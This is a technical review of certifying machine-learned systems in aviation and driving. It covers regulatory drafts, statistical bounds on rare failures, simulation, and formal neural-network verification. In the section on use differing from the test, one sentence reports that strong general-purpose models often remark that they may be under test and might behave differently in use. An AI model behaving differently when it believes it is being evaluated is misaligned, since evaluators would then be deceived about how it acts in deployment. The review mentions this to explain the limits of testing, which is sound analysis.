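The FAA and Daedalean tried the W-shaped process between September 2020 and September 2021 on a real product, a landing aid for small aeroplanes that uses a camera under the wing. One network finds the runway in the image. A second takes a 128-by-128-pixel crop and produces six numbers that describe the runway's outline. Conventional code then works out the aircraft's position from these numbers and the runway's width, which it looks up in a database. The system's domain included daylight, visibility of at least 4 km and distances of 0.3 to 2 nautical miles from the runway.

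Balduzzi and colleagues at Daedalean used more than 200,000 labelled real images from 14 airports and more than 30,000 synthetic ones. They held back several validation sets. One consisted of random frames, some taken a fraction of a second before or after a training image, so the researchers expected the network to do about as well on it as in training. Others tested the network more realistically because they contained whole landing approaches, or runways that were absent from the training data.

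To measure coverage, they divided the aircraft's possible positions into 1,000 cells and found images for about 700 of them. Most of the empty cells were positions that are dangerous to fly, such as a steep approach from well off to one side. The data also included too little bad weather, no desert and no runways wider than 50 metres. They concluded that the data was not complete enough.

They did not collect a test set either, citing the cost and the early stage of the design, and used the validation sets instead. When they calculated a sample performance guarantee, they assumed a million test images that they did not have and left out one runway on which the network's errors were clearly biased. The calculation therefore illustrates a method but does not guarantee anything about the system that flew.

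On 31 March 2021 the company demonstrated a prototype in Florida with FAA staff on board, over two flights and 18 approaches. The prototype worked well on a runway from the training data, although it lost the runway for a few seconds when the pilot turned sharply. The onboard computer was too slow to run the first network more than once every 1.4 seconds. The system gave good guidance on two of four approaches to an unfamiliar runway. On the other two, a parallel runway came into view first and the system never locked on to the right one, but its estimates were so uncertain that it gave no guidance. Between airports, it briefly tracked a river with two bridges as if it were a runway.

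The second flight began shortly before sunset, in strong glare. The system handled three approaches to another unfamiliar runway, though it slightly underestimated distance and height because the database had the wrong runway width. As the light faded, it detected the runway later and later. By the final landing, conditions were well outside its domain and it did not engage. FAA pilots said they could see the runway in the evening light when the system did not detect it.

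Daedalean's engineers judged that the system had performed well and that they understood its failures. Most of those failures arose outside the second network, the part they had analysed most closely. Problems such as a slow computer, a wrong database entry or a confusing pair of runways are likely to show up only in the later steps of the W, which are carried out on the target hardware and in the whole system. The engineers had also switched off the monitor meant to recognise unfamiliar images, because it was unfinished. Eighteen approaches in one day show that a company can carry out most of the process, but they are far too few to establish a failure rate.

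### What MLEAP found about the available methods

EASA commissioned a two-year project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find out which methods developers could use to meet the agency's objectives. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out the project and reported in May 2024. They worked with three applications: transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, finding aircraft damage in photographs, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft.

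*MLEAP* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues) reviewed more than 80 references on data completeness and representativeness and identified more than 15 factors that affect their assessment. Ideally, a method would isolate each factor, but none of the methods tested isolated even a few. All gave imprecise information that experts had to interpret. Some worked on tables of numbers and on images, but the experiments on speech produced nothing useful. *MLEAP* still considers the results encouraging and rejects few methods outright. It recommends starting from the operational design domain, which determines what data to collect, and then using the trained model's errors to find what is missing. An assessor should therefore be suspicious of a single "completeness score" from a software tool.

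On generalisation, EASA asks for quantified bounds. A typical bound has the form

$$P\big(|E_{\text{out}} - E_{\text{in}}| < \varepsilon\big) > 1 - \delta$$

where $E_{\text{in}}$ is the average error on the developer's data, $E_{\text{out}}$ is the average error on all the cases the model could meet, $\varepsilon$ is the largest gap that the developer will tolerate and $\delta$ is a small probability that the sample was misleading. The bound holds only if the developer's data is a random sample of the cases met in use, which is why so much of the W concerns data.

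Some bounds on a model's accuracy are calculated from its complexity and training data, without a separate test. For large networks these are often too loose to be useful. Balduzzi and colleagues cite one that guaranteed an accuracy of just over 5% for an image classifier whose measured accuracy was 65%. Galibert and colleagues add that, for some complexity measures based on the size of the weights, models with better values generalise worse. Bounds based on test results are tighter but require a great deal of data. Galibert and colleagues also list common mistakes that invalidate results, including unsuitable training objectives, badly divided data and performance measures that do not fit the task.

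On robustness, the project distinguishes five levels of disturbance by what they change in an image. For the braking system, a disturbance might affect single pixels (camera noise), the general conditions (a wet road at night), an object (a person carrying a mattress), the scene (a crowd at a bus stop) or the whole course of events (a child running out from behind a van). Good results at one level are weak evidence about the others, because a detector can work despite camera noise and still miss the person with the mattress.

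### A standard and rules that are still drafts

Since 2019, a joint committee of SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, has been writing a common aviation standard for this work, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 at SAE. It is meant to do for trained models what DO-178C, which both the FAA and EASA accept, does for conventional software.

SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes the committee's draft standard to the FAA. The first issue covers only models that developers train offline by supervised learning and freeze before use. It applies to aircraft and air traffic control equipment, up to assurance level C or the equivalent level for ground equipment. Manufacturers must analyse the hazards first, and cannot use the standard if the result is level A or B. Balduzzi and colleagues assigned the landing aid's guidance function level C if it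 only advises a pilot, who can look out of the window, and level A if it steers an aircraft with nobody on board to check it. The standard could therefore cover a network in one product but not the same network in another.

The first issue also excludes human factors and information security. A manufacturer could follow it fully and still have no evidence that the pilot would notice bad advice, even though the pilot's presence justified level C. Separate groups are working on both subjects, and a second issue is to add techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards instead of labelled examples.

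The standard is years late. In 2021 the committee expected to publish it by the end of 2022. A first ballot at SAE ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. The target then became June 2026, but EUROCAE (2026) still listed the standard as under development that month. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still described ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

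The delay matters to EASA, which wants to use the standard to support new rules. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). It contains general specifications for trustworthy AI, meant to apply the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to aviation. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that it covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not published its responses. A second proposal will apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, expected it in 2026.

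Until the rules take effect, developers work from EASA's concept paper. EASA describes the paper's second issue, from March 2024, as usable objectives rather than definitive guidance, but can refer to it in individual certification projects. EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue in June and took comments until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that reason with explicit rules) and level 3 systems, whose human user may be far away or absent. The wider scope does not by itself mean that EASA will approve such systems sooner. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept only models trained offline by supervised learning, and none at level A or B.

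### Evidence about the process or about the model?

The FAA's more basic objection to the draft standard is that it concentrates on how developers make a model rather than on the model they install. The agency wants applicants to write requirements for six characteristics of each trained system and then show that the deployed system meets them, using specific evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues list the six, and the table's last column applies them to the pedestrian detector.

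| Characteristic | Meaning | Question about the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs agree with the expected outputs in the developer's data | How well do its boxes match the labelled ones? |
| Behaviour | What the model does inside its operational design domain, and outside it | What does it do in thick fog? |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of error when the model makes predictions | What share of pedestrians will it miss on new streets? |
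| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good a calculated output is | When it gives a score of 0.9, is it right nine times out of ten? |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes | How far does camera noise move the score? |
| Data completeness | Whether the data covers all valid inputs | Are there images for every cell that can occur? |

An experiment by D'Amour and colleagues supports the FAA's position. They trained 50 image classifiers with different random seeds. The process records would have been nearly identical, so only measurements of each finished network could show which ones performed well on degraded images.

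The committee has not published a point-by-point reply, but it defended the draft's approach in a presentation to an FAA meeting in August 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE argue that the draft guards against the technology's novelty by excluding online learning and the two highest assurance levels, and by requiring more evidence as the possible harm increases. The requirements for the whole system determine the performance and data quality that the model needs. The committee calls this a performance-based approach, because safety in machine learning is a matter of performance thresholds and accepted error. It also argues that a deployed model, like any other software, is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified.

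That last claim is hard to apply to a detector that is expected to miss some pedestrians. It makes sense only if "correct" means that the miss rate stays below a stated limit, and someone then has to measure the finished model's miss rate, as the FAA wants.

Measurements, however, depend on how the test data was produced. If annotators overlooked a pedestrian, a detector's score won't fall when it misses the same person. If engineers tuned the model on the test images, its expected error will look too low, and an assessor can't find out why by examining the weights. The FAA's own list includes data completeness, which an assessor can't judge without knowing how the developer chose and collected the data. Measurements and process records therefore provide different information, but the FAA has the stronger case that measurements should decide an approval, because passengers depend on the installed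 weights rather than the records.

Manufacturers could have to prepare two sets of evidence for one product because of the disagreement. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace and so have an interest in avoiding that expense, want the two agencies to run joint pilot projects and recognise each other's findings. In the meantime, they advise companies to make trained components modular so that they can meet the stricter of the two agencies' requirements. The FAA still agrees on the necessary evidence case by case, as it did for a Collins function that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots.

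## How much can testing show about rare failures?

The FAA wants measurements of the finished system, but how much they prove depends on the amount of testing. Suppose the hypothetical braking system drives for 1,000 hours without a failure. It might still fail once every 2,000 hours on average, because a system with that failure rate would have a 61% chance of passing the test.

To see what a clean run does rule out, let $p$ be the probability of a failure in any one hour, and assume that $p$ never changes and that the hours are independent. The probability of $n$ hours without a failure is then $(1-p)^n$. The manufacturer can reject any value of $p$ that would have made a clean run less than 5% likely. At the borderline,

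$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

because $\ln 0.05$ is −2.996 and $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. After $n$ failure-free hours, the manufacturer can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. The 95% describes the test: a system with a higher rate would have failed at least once in 95% of such tests. It is not the probability that this particular system is good enough, which also depends on what engineers knew beforehand.

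The table applies the bound to the aviation targets.

| Target rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One system, running nonstop | 1,000 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

A company with a large test fleet could complete the test in the second row, which corresponds to level C, the highest level in the draft aviation standard. If the system fails once during the test, the required time rises from 300,000 hours to about 474,000. If engineers then correct the fault, they have a new version, and strictly speaking, the count of test hours starts again from zero.

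### Measuring an error rate

The pedestrian detector by itself misses a few people in every hundred, so its developers can't hope for a clean run. They measure its error rate on a test set and need to know how far that figure may be from the truth. An inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 gives a bound of the kind EASA asks for:

$$P\big(|E_{\text{out}} - E_{\text{in}}| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

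As before, $E_{\text{in}}$ is the measured error rate and $E_{\text{out}}$ the true one, and $n$ is the number of independent test cases. For a margin of 1 percentage point at 95% confidence, the right-hand side has to equal 0.05 with $\varepsilon = 0.01$:

$$n = \frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2 \times 0.01^2} = \frac{3.689}{0.0002} \approx 18{,}400$$

If the detector misses 2% of 18,400 pedestrians, the team can say its true miss rate is between 1% and 3%. A margin ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many cases, or 1.84 million. These figures come from Hoeffding's bound, which is conservative because it holds whatever the true error rate is. If the team already knew the rate was about 2%, it could use a standard approximation and would need only about 750 cases for the original margin of one percentage point.

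The bound is impractical for rare failures, since a margin of 1 in 100,000 would require 18 billion cases. Even the 18,400 cases are harder to collect than the number suggests, because they must be separate encounters rather than successive images of the same people.

### When use differs from the test

Both bounds assume that the test cases are a random sample of the cases the system will meet in use. That assumption fails for the detector that misses 1.4% of people on ordinary streets but 6.7% outside a festival. After 18,400 test cases from ordinary streets, Hoeffding's bound puts its true miss rate below 2.4%. The team could not learn from this calculation that the detector does worse outside the festival, and more test cases from the same streets would only give a more precise estimate of the miss rate on ordinary streets.

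The zero-failure bound has the same weakness. If 0.1% of a 300,000-hour test took place in fog, that is only 300 hours. A clean record over those hours shows only that the failure rate in fog is below 1 in 100 per hour, so a customer on a foggy coast can't rely on the whole test's figure of 1 in 100,000.

During tests, the strongest general-purpose models often produce text stating that they may be under test. This further weakens the evidence, because they might behave differently in use.

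### The case against relying on tests alone

Two papers from 1993 argued that, for the strictest targets, no testing method can avoid these numbers, however ingenious it is. In one of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system that is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour flights. The average wait for a single failure would be 1.14 million years with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They then went through the shortcuts that engineers had proposed.

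Some engineers hoped to extrapolate from how a program's failure rate falls as bugs are fixed. In one experiment, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after one correction to under 0.001 after six. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 corrections, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

Faster testing works for some systems that receive inputs slowly. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, 1.3 years of testing would be enough. But a flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second, and the braking network receives 30. A manufacturer could replay recorded images at high speed, but it would still have to collect new situations and label them. Butler and Finelli make a similar point about conventional software, where checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

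The last shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million executions and the failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in a trillion. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The assumption is harder to check when the programs are more reliable. If two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing probably won't reveal a joint failure. Neural networks trained on the same images are unlikely to fail more independently, since they learn from data with the same gaps and wrong labels.

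The other paper asked what a clean record says about the future. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, took an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for $t_0$ hours without failing. For this observer, the probability that it will run for another $t$ hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing, and about one chance in a million of running another billion. An observer who wants to be confident that it will run for another billion hours must therefore have most of that confidence before the test begins.

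The two researchers found that a good development process provides little of that confidence. If a method has succeeded on all $n$ earlier projects, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will succeed next time is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes in ten projects, the chance of failure is still 1 in 12. Combining a good process with a long test helps, but not dramatically. They thought mathematical proof might one day do more for small, well-understood programs. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the IEC 61508 standard highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level but states that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

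### 275 million miles

Road deaths are rare enough to raise the same problem for driverless cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than this. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

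That is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. To estimate a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20%, the researchers would have to observe 96 deaths. That would require 8.8 billion miles of driving, which would take the same fleet 400 years. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so about 4 million miles without an injury would match the human record.

Derek Jones criticised the assumption of 100 cars on a mailing list for safety engineers in December 2025. He called the 400-year figure "just silly", since 100,000 cars driving an hour a day on 250 days a year would cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow mass operation in the first place. That decision has to be made before 100,000 cars are on the road. Waymo's mileage record, for example, can inform a decision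 to expand its service but could not have supported the decision to start it.

Strigini also accepts that the calculation assumes cars and roads don't change, which is normally false. He defends this assumption as a best case. That is reasonable, because a clean record that is too short to support a claim when nothing changes is also too short when the software and streets change.

### Counting what engineers already know

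Before a road test starts, the manufacturer's engineers have already analysed hazards, run simulations and perhaps added a simple backup system that they can verify by conventional methods. Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with the test results, but it normally requires the assessor to state how likely every possible failure rate is. Few assessors could justify such a detailed statement, and when failures are rare the conclusion depends heavily on it.

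Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. In the version that Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied to driverless cars, the assessor states a probability $c$ that the car meets its design goal, a death rate of $g$ per mile, and a floor below which no car's rate could fall. The method then searches all the sets of beliefs that fit this statement for the one least favourable to the claim. To claim that the rate is below a bound $b$, which must be higher than $g$, the least favourable case after $n$ miles without a death is that the car either only just meets the goal or only just exceeds the bound. The assessor's confidence in the claim is then approximately

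$$\frac{c}{c + (1-c)\,e^{-n(b-g)}}$$

Zhao and colleagues set a goal of one hundredth of the human death rate and an upper bound equal to the human rate. An assessor who is 90% sure beforehand that the system meets the goal needs 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure, to be 95% confident that its death rate is within the bound. An assessor who is only 10% sure beforehand needs 476 million miles.

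The saving comes almost entirely from the 90% prior confidence. The formula gives 90% before any driving, so the 69 million miles add five percentage points. Under Littlewood and Strigini's rule for processes, eight earlier cars that all met the goal would justify exactly 90%, but showing by driving that just one of them met it would take about 27.5 billion miles. The prior confidence therefore has to come from something other than driving, such as a backup simple enough to verify. The method also never supports a claim stricter than the design goal, however far the car drives.

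If an assessor starts out 90% confident that a car meets its safety goal, one death during the test raises the required distance from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The increase is this large because, in the least favourable case, a car that meets its goal would almost never kill anyone, so a death is strong evidence that the car doesn't meet it. Moving to a new city or installing a new version also requires more testing. An assessor who is 99% sure that the new version is no worse needs another 19 million miles, while one who is 80% sure needs another 170 million.

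Poor records can make this conservative method too optimistic, even when an assessor applies it correctly. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that decides whether to let a car's planned manoeuvre go ahead. The monitor can fail by stepping in needlessly or by missing a danger, but a log may record only that it failed. The missing detail makes no difference until there is a failure. In one example, the monitor fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who knows which kind of failure it was needs around 10 trillion further correct decisions to regain the lost confidence. An assessor with the coarse log needs only about a thousandth as many, and so regains confidence too soon.

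The same researchers relaxed the assumption that trials are independent. In their example, if there is any doubt about independence, the worst-case confidence eventually falls as the clean run gets longer. Hours on the road come in stretches of similar conditions, so a very long clean run may only mean that the conditions stayed easy.

### Staging rare events

If dangerous situations are rare on the road, testers can produce them more often and correct for the higher frequency afterwards, a method called importance sampling. Suppose a child steps out from behind a van in 1 of every 100,000 encounters with pedestrians, and the braking system fails in 10% of those cases. Such failures occur once in a million encounters, so a team would need 500 million ordinary encounters to see about 500 of them.

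Instead, the team simulates 10,000 encounters, half of them with a child behind a van, and sees 500 failures. Because this situation is 50,000 times as common in the simulation as on the road, each failure counts as 1/50,000:

$$\frac{500 \times \frac{1}{50{,}000}}{10{,}000} = 10^{-6}$$

The team gets the right answer with a fraction of the work, but only if it knows how often children really step out from behind vans. If it assumes 1 in 100,000 and the true figure is 1 in 10,000, the failure rate is ten times the estimate.

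A less obvious problem is that the other 5,000 simulated encounters are too few to confirm the low estimate. Even if the system passed all of them, the zero-failure bound shows only that it fails in fewer than 600 of every million ordinary encounters, while the team has just calculated a rate of one in a million. The estimate is therefore believable only if the team has good reason to think that nearly all failures happen in the situations it chose to stage. Hazard analysis can supply part of that reason, but it can't guarantee that the list of situations is complete.

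### Checking the simulator

Staged tests of this kind mostly take place in simulation, because sending real children into the road thousands of times would be too dangerous. Zhao and colleagues report that by 2020 Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on roads and simulated more than 10 billion. Simulated miles are cheap and repeatable, but they count as evidence only to the extent that the simulator accurately reproduces the conditions that make the system fail. For example, faint camera noise and image compression can change a network's output, and a simulator might leave out both.

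A team can validate a simulator by repeating real tests in it and comparing the outcomes. If the two agree in all of 1,000 test-track runs, the zero-failure bound still allows them to disagree in 0.3% of similar runs. That is 3,000 disagreements per million runs, a large error for a simulator meant to measure a failure rate of one per million. The track runs also use dummies and cover only situations that are safe to stage, so the agreement is weak evidence about the cases where the team most needs the simulator. Simulation is much better at finding failures than at proving them rare, because the team can check a simulated failure with one real test.

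Interpreting even road data may require a simulator. Salako and Muhammad point out that a safe outcome after a car brakes does not show that the car had to brake. To decide whether the braking was a false alarm, analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without it, including how other road users would have reacted.

### Estimating each situation separately

An overall failure rate also hides differences between situations. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides the operational design domain into situations, such as fog at dawn or dusk, and keeps a separate count for each. The counts can come from a system that runs in "shadow mode", observing real traffic without controlling the car. When the situation is uncertain, the system splits each result between the counts according to the estimated probability of each situation. If the estimated probability of rain is 80%, for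 example, a miss adds 0.8 to the rain count and 0.2 to the dry count.

The method turns $r$ successes and $s$ failures into three numbers that add up to 1: belief $r/(r+s+2)$, disbelief $s/(r+s+2)$ and uncertainty $2/(r+s+2)$. With no data, uncertainty is 1. By default, the expected success rate is belief plus half the uncertainty.

The researchers tried this on a modern object detector and a public collection of driving images.

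| Situation | People detected | People missed | Expected detection rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% | 0.083 |

The overall figure of 65% looks very certain but is badly wrong for fog at dawn or dusk. The fog result is stronger evidence than Herd and colleagues suggest when they treat it mainly as a sign that more testing is needed, or that the car should not operate in such conditions. If the 22 people are independent cases, a 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 8% to 45%, so the detector is clearly worse in fog, though the size of the difference is uncertain. The cases may not be independent, since several people could come from the same image.

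When the researchers weighted each situation by how often it occurred, they got the same 65% but with 21 times the uncertainty of the simple total. This larger uncertainty is more realistic, though it still depends on correct weather labels. Counting clear-day results as fog made the detector look better in fog, and there were so few real fog cases that a few labelling mistakes were enough to do this. The method also treats missing a person far away the same as missing one directly in front of the car, and assumes a constant failure rate within each situation.

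Finer divisions would make that assumption more plausible but leave less data in each. If the team used all 21,600 cells of the braking system's largest grid, most cells would have no more cases than fog had in this experiment. Coarser divisions would again hide faults in averages. If the developers sort their results only by weather and time of day, a detector that misses every person in reflective strips will look only slightly worse on clear nights.

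## Can a trained model be proved safe?

A test on 18,400 pedestrians gives an average miss rate, but it covers only the images in the test. Formal verification of a neural network covers every input in a stated region. Engineers choose a region $X$ and a property $\psi$ of the output, and a program called a verifier tries to prove that

$$\psi\big(f(x)\big)\ \text{holds for every } x \in X$$

The verifier looks for a counterexample, an input in the region that breaks the property. If it finds one, it has refuted the property, and engineers can run that input to see the fault. If it shows that no counterexample exists, it has proved the property. It may also run out of time or memory before doing either, and then nobody knows whether the property holds.

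### A network with two neurons

Many networks consist of ReLU neurons, which leave a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into 0. A ReLU is active when its input is positive and inactive otherwise. A very small network of this kind is

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x-1), \qquad x \text{ from 0 to 2}$$

Suppose the requirement is that $y$ never falls below −0.5. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, $y$ rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. The true range is therefore 0 to 1, so the requirement holds. Nobody could work this out by hand for a network with thousands of neurons.

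The automatic method that needs the least computation is interval arithmetic, which records the lowest and highest value each neuron could have. Here ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2 and ReLU(x − 1) between 0 and 1, so $y$ lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the requirement. The −1 comes from combining the first neuron's value at $x = 0$ with the second neuron's value at $x = 2$, although both neurons always receive the same $x$.

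Splitting the region at $x = 1$ helps:

| Part of the region | ReLU(x) | ReLU(x − 1) | Bounds on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |

In both parts $y$ is at least 0, which proves that it never falls below −0.5. The upper bound is still 2, so to prove that $y$ never exceeds 1.1, the verifier would have to cut the right-hand part into ten pieces. In this procedure, called branch-and-bound, the verifier calculates bounds, splits the region wherever they are too loose, and calculates again.

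Tighter bounds reduce the number of splits a verifier needs. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes CROWN, a method that encloses each ReLU between two straight lines to track how every neuron depends on the original input. In the example, the first ReLU equals $x$ over the whole region, and the second never rises above the line $x/2$. So $y$ is at least $x - x/2$, which is never negative, and the requirement follows without any split. The second ReLU also never falls below the line $x - 1$, so $y$ is at most 1. The flat line at 0 is also a valid lower line, but it gives a looser upper bound of 2. A refinement, α-CROWN, therefore adjusts the slopes to make the bounds as tight as possible.

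Constraint solvers treat the network as a set of equations and search for an $x$ that makes $y$ less than −0.5. Once the solver fixes which ReLUs are active, all the equations are linear and easy to solve. If the second ReLU is inactive, $y = x$, which is never negative here. If it is active, $y = 1$. Neither case allows a counterexample, so the property holds.

With $n$ ReLUs there are up to $2^n$ such cases, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$ for 300 neurons. Verifiers skip most of them, because the bounds often show that a neuron is active, or inactive, throughout the region. But *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. Interval bounds are quick to compute even for large networks, but they get looser with each layer.

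Memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin verified a network with a single hidden layer of 262,144 neurons. Its weights took up about 4 GB, but the calculation needed almost 27 GB. Dividing the work between two graphics processors halved the memory each one needed. In deeper networks, however, dividing the work meant that the program had to fall back on intervals for some layers, and in a six-layer network the bounds moved by more than 700. Dividing only the stored weights left the bounds exactly the same but saved less memory.

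### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early version looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 GB, which was a lot for certified aircraft computers, so developers replaced the table with 45 small neural networks totalling less than 3 MB. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

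Earlier certification work relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient because a network can give bad advice between the tested points. They wrote ten properties and checked them with their own constraint solver, Reluplex. The table lists seven of these properties in simplified form.

| Situation | Required behaviour | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
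| Intruder distant and much slower | "Clear of conflict" scores below a threshold | Proved for 41 networks; time ran out for 4 |
| Similar | "Clear of conflict" is never the worst-ranked advice | Proved for 1 network, refuted for 35 |
| Intruder directly ahead (two properties) | Never "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 networks checked |
| Intruder near, approaching from the left | "Strong right" | Proved for the 1 network checked |
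| Large vertical separation | Never a strong turn | Time ran out for the 1 network checked |
| Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left" | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Refuted for the 1 network checked |

Reluplex also proved the other three properties, each on one network. The first row alone took about 110 hours of computing. The 35 refutations in the second row turned out to be acceptable because the property itself was wrong. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so they may continue a turn even when the intruder is far away. The last row revealed a real fault, a disagreement with the original table that the developers planned to correct by retraining.

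### The 2026 verification competition

Researchers compare verifiers every year at VNN-COMP, where the organisers run all the tools on hardware of equal cost. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools answered all 186 ACAS Xu questions, proving 139 and refuting 47, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound. It answered 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, including these:

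| Networks | Proved | Refuted | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining life of aircraft parts (60,000 to 262,000 weights) | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| VGGNet-16, an image classifier (138 million weights) | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Simplified object detector for images of 52 by 52 pixels | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Small vision transformers (68,000 to 76,000 weights) | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers (0.9 to 1.8 million weights) | 0 | 36 | 9 |
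| Image classifiers trained to make proofs easier | 27 | 11 | 22 |

Network size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. VGGNet-16 was the largest network in the competition, but some of its questions allowed changes to only one pixel. Transformers, the design behind language models, contain operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU. The easy transformer questions had also been removed, so the table does not show how often a proof would succeed on an ordinary image.

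Verifiers are far from being able to prove current language models safe. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, had to analyse GPT-2, a language model from 2019, one layer at a time, because verifiers cannot yet follow a set of inputs through the whole model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) likewise calculated bounds for the first two layers of a GPT-2 version with 124 million weights.

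Developers can train a network to make proofs about it easier, but this usually makes the network less accurate. One classifier in the competition labels 84% of its test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that 66% stay correct when the brightness of every pixel changes by up to 2 steps out of 255. For a network trained to withstand 8 steps, the figures are 57% and 35%.

Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, far more than any other tool. However, it gave ten wrong answers on other questions, and the question setters had removed nearly all cases with counterexamples, so a false proof could easily go unnoticed. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code, came second overall with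 no wrong answers. The organisers eventually want every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check, and an assessor would have good reason to ask for the same.

### Randomized smoothing

Networks too large to verify have a probabilistic alternative that only requires running them. A program makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to every pixel, has the network classify each copy and takes the majority answer. This procedure is called the smoothed classifier. A small change to the original image only slightly changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can change only a limited share of the votes.

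Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter calculated that limit in 2019. If a noisy copy receives the label "pedestrian" with probability at least $p$, where $p$ is more than one half, the majority stays the same for every change smaller than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values.

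Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, $\sigma$ is 0.25, and the model labels all 1,000 noisy copies of an image "pedestrian". The zero-failure bound then puts $p$ at 0.997 or higher with 95% confidence, so $R$ is 0.25 × 2.75, or about 0.69. The statistical inference is more reliable here than in road tests because the program generates the noise, so the samples are known to be independent.

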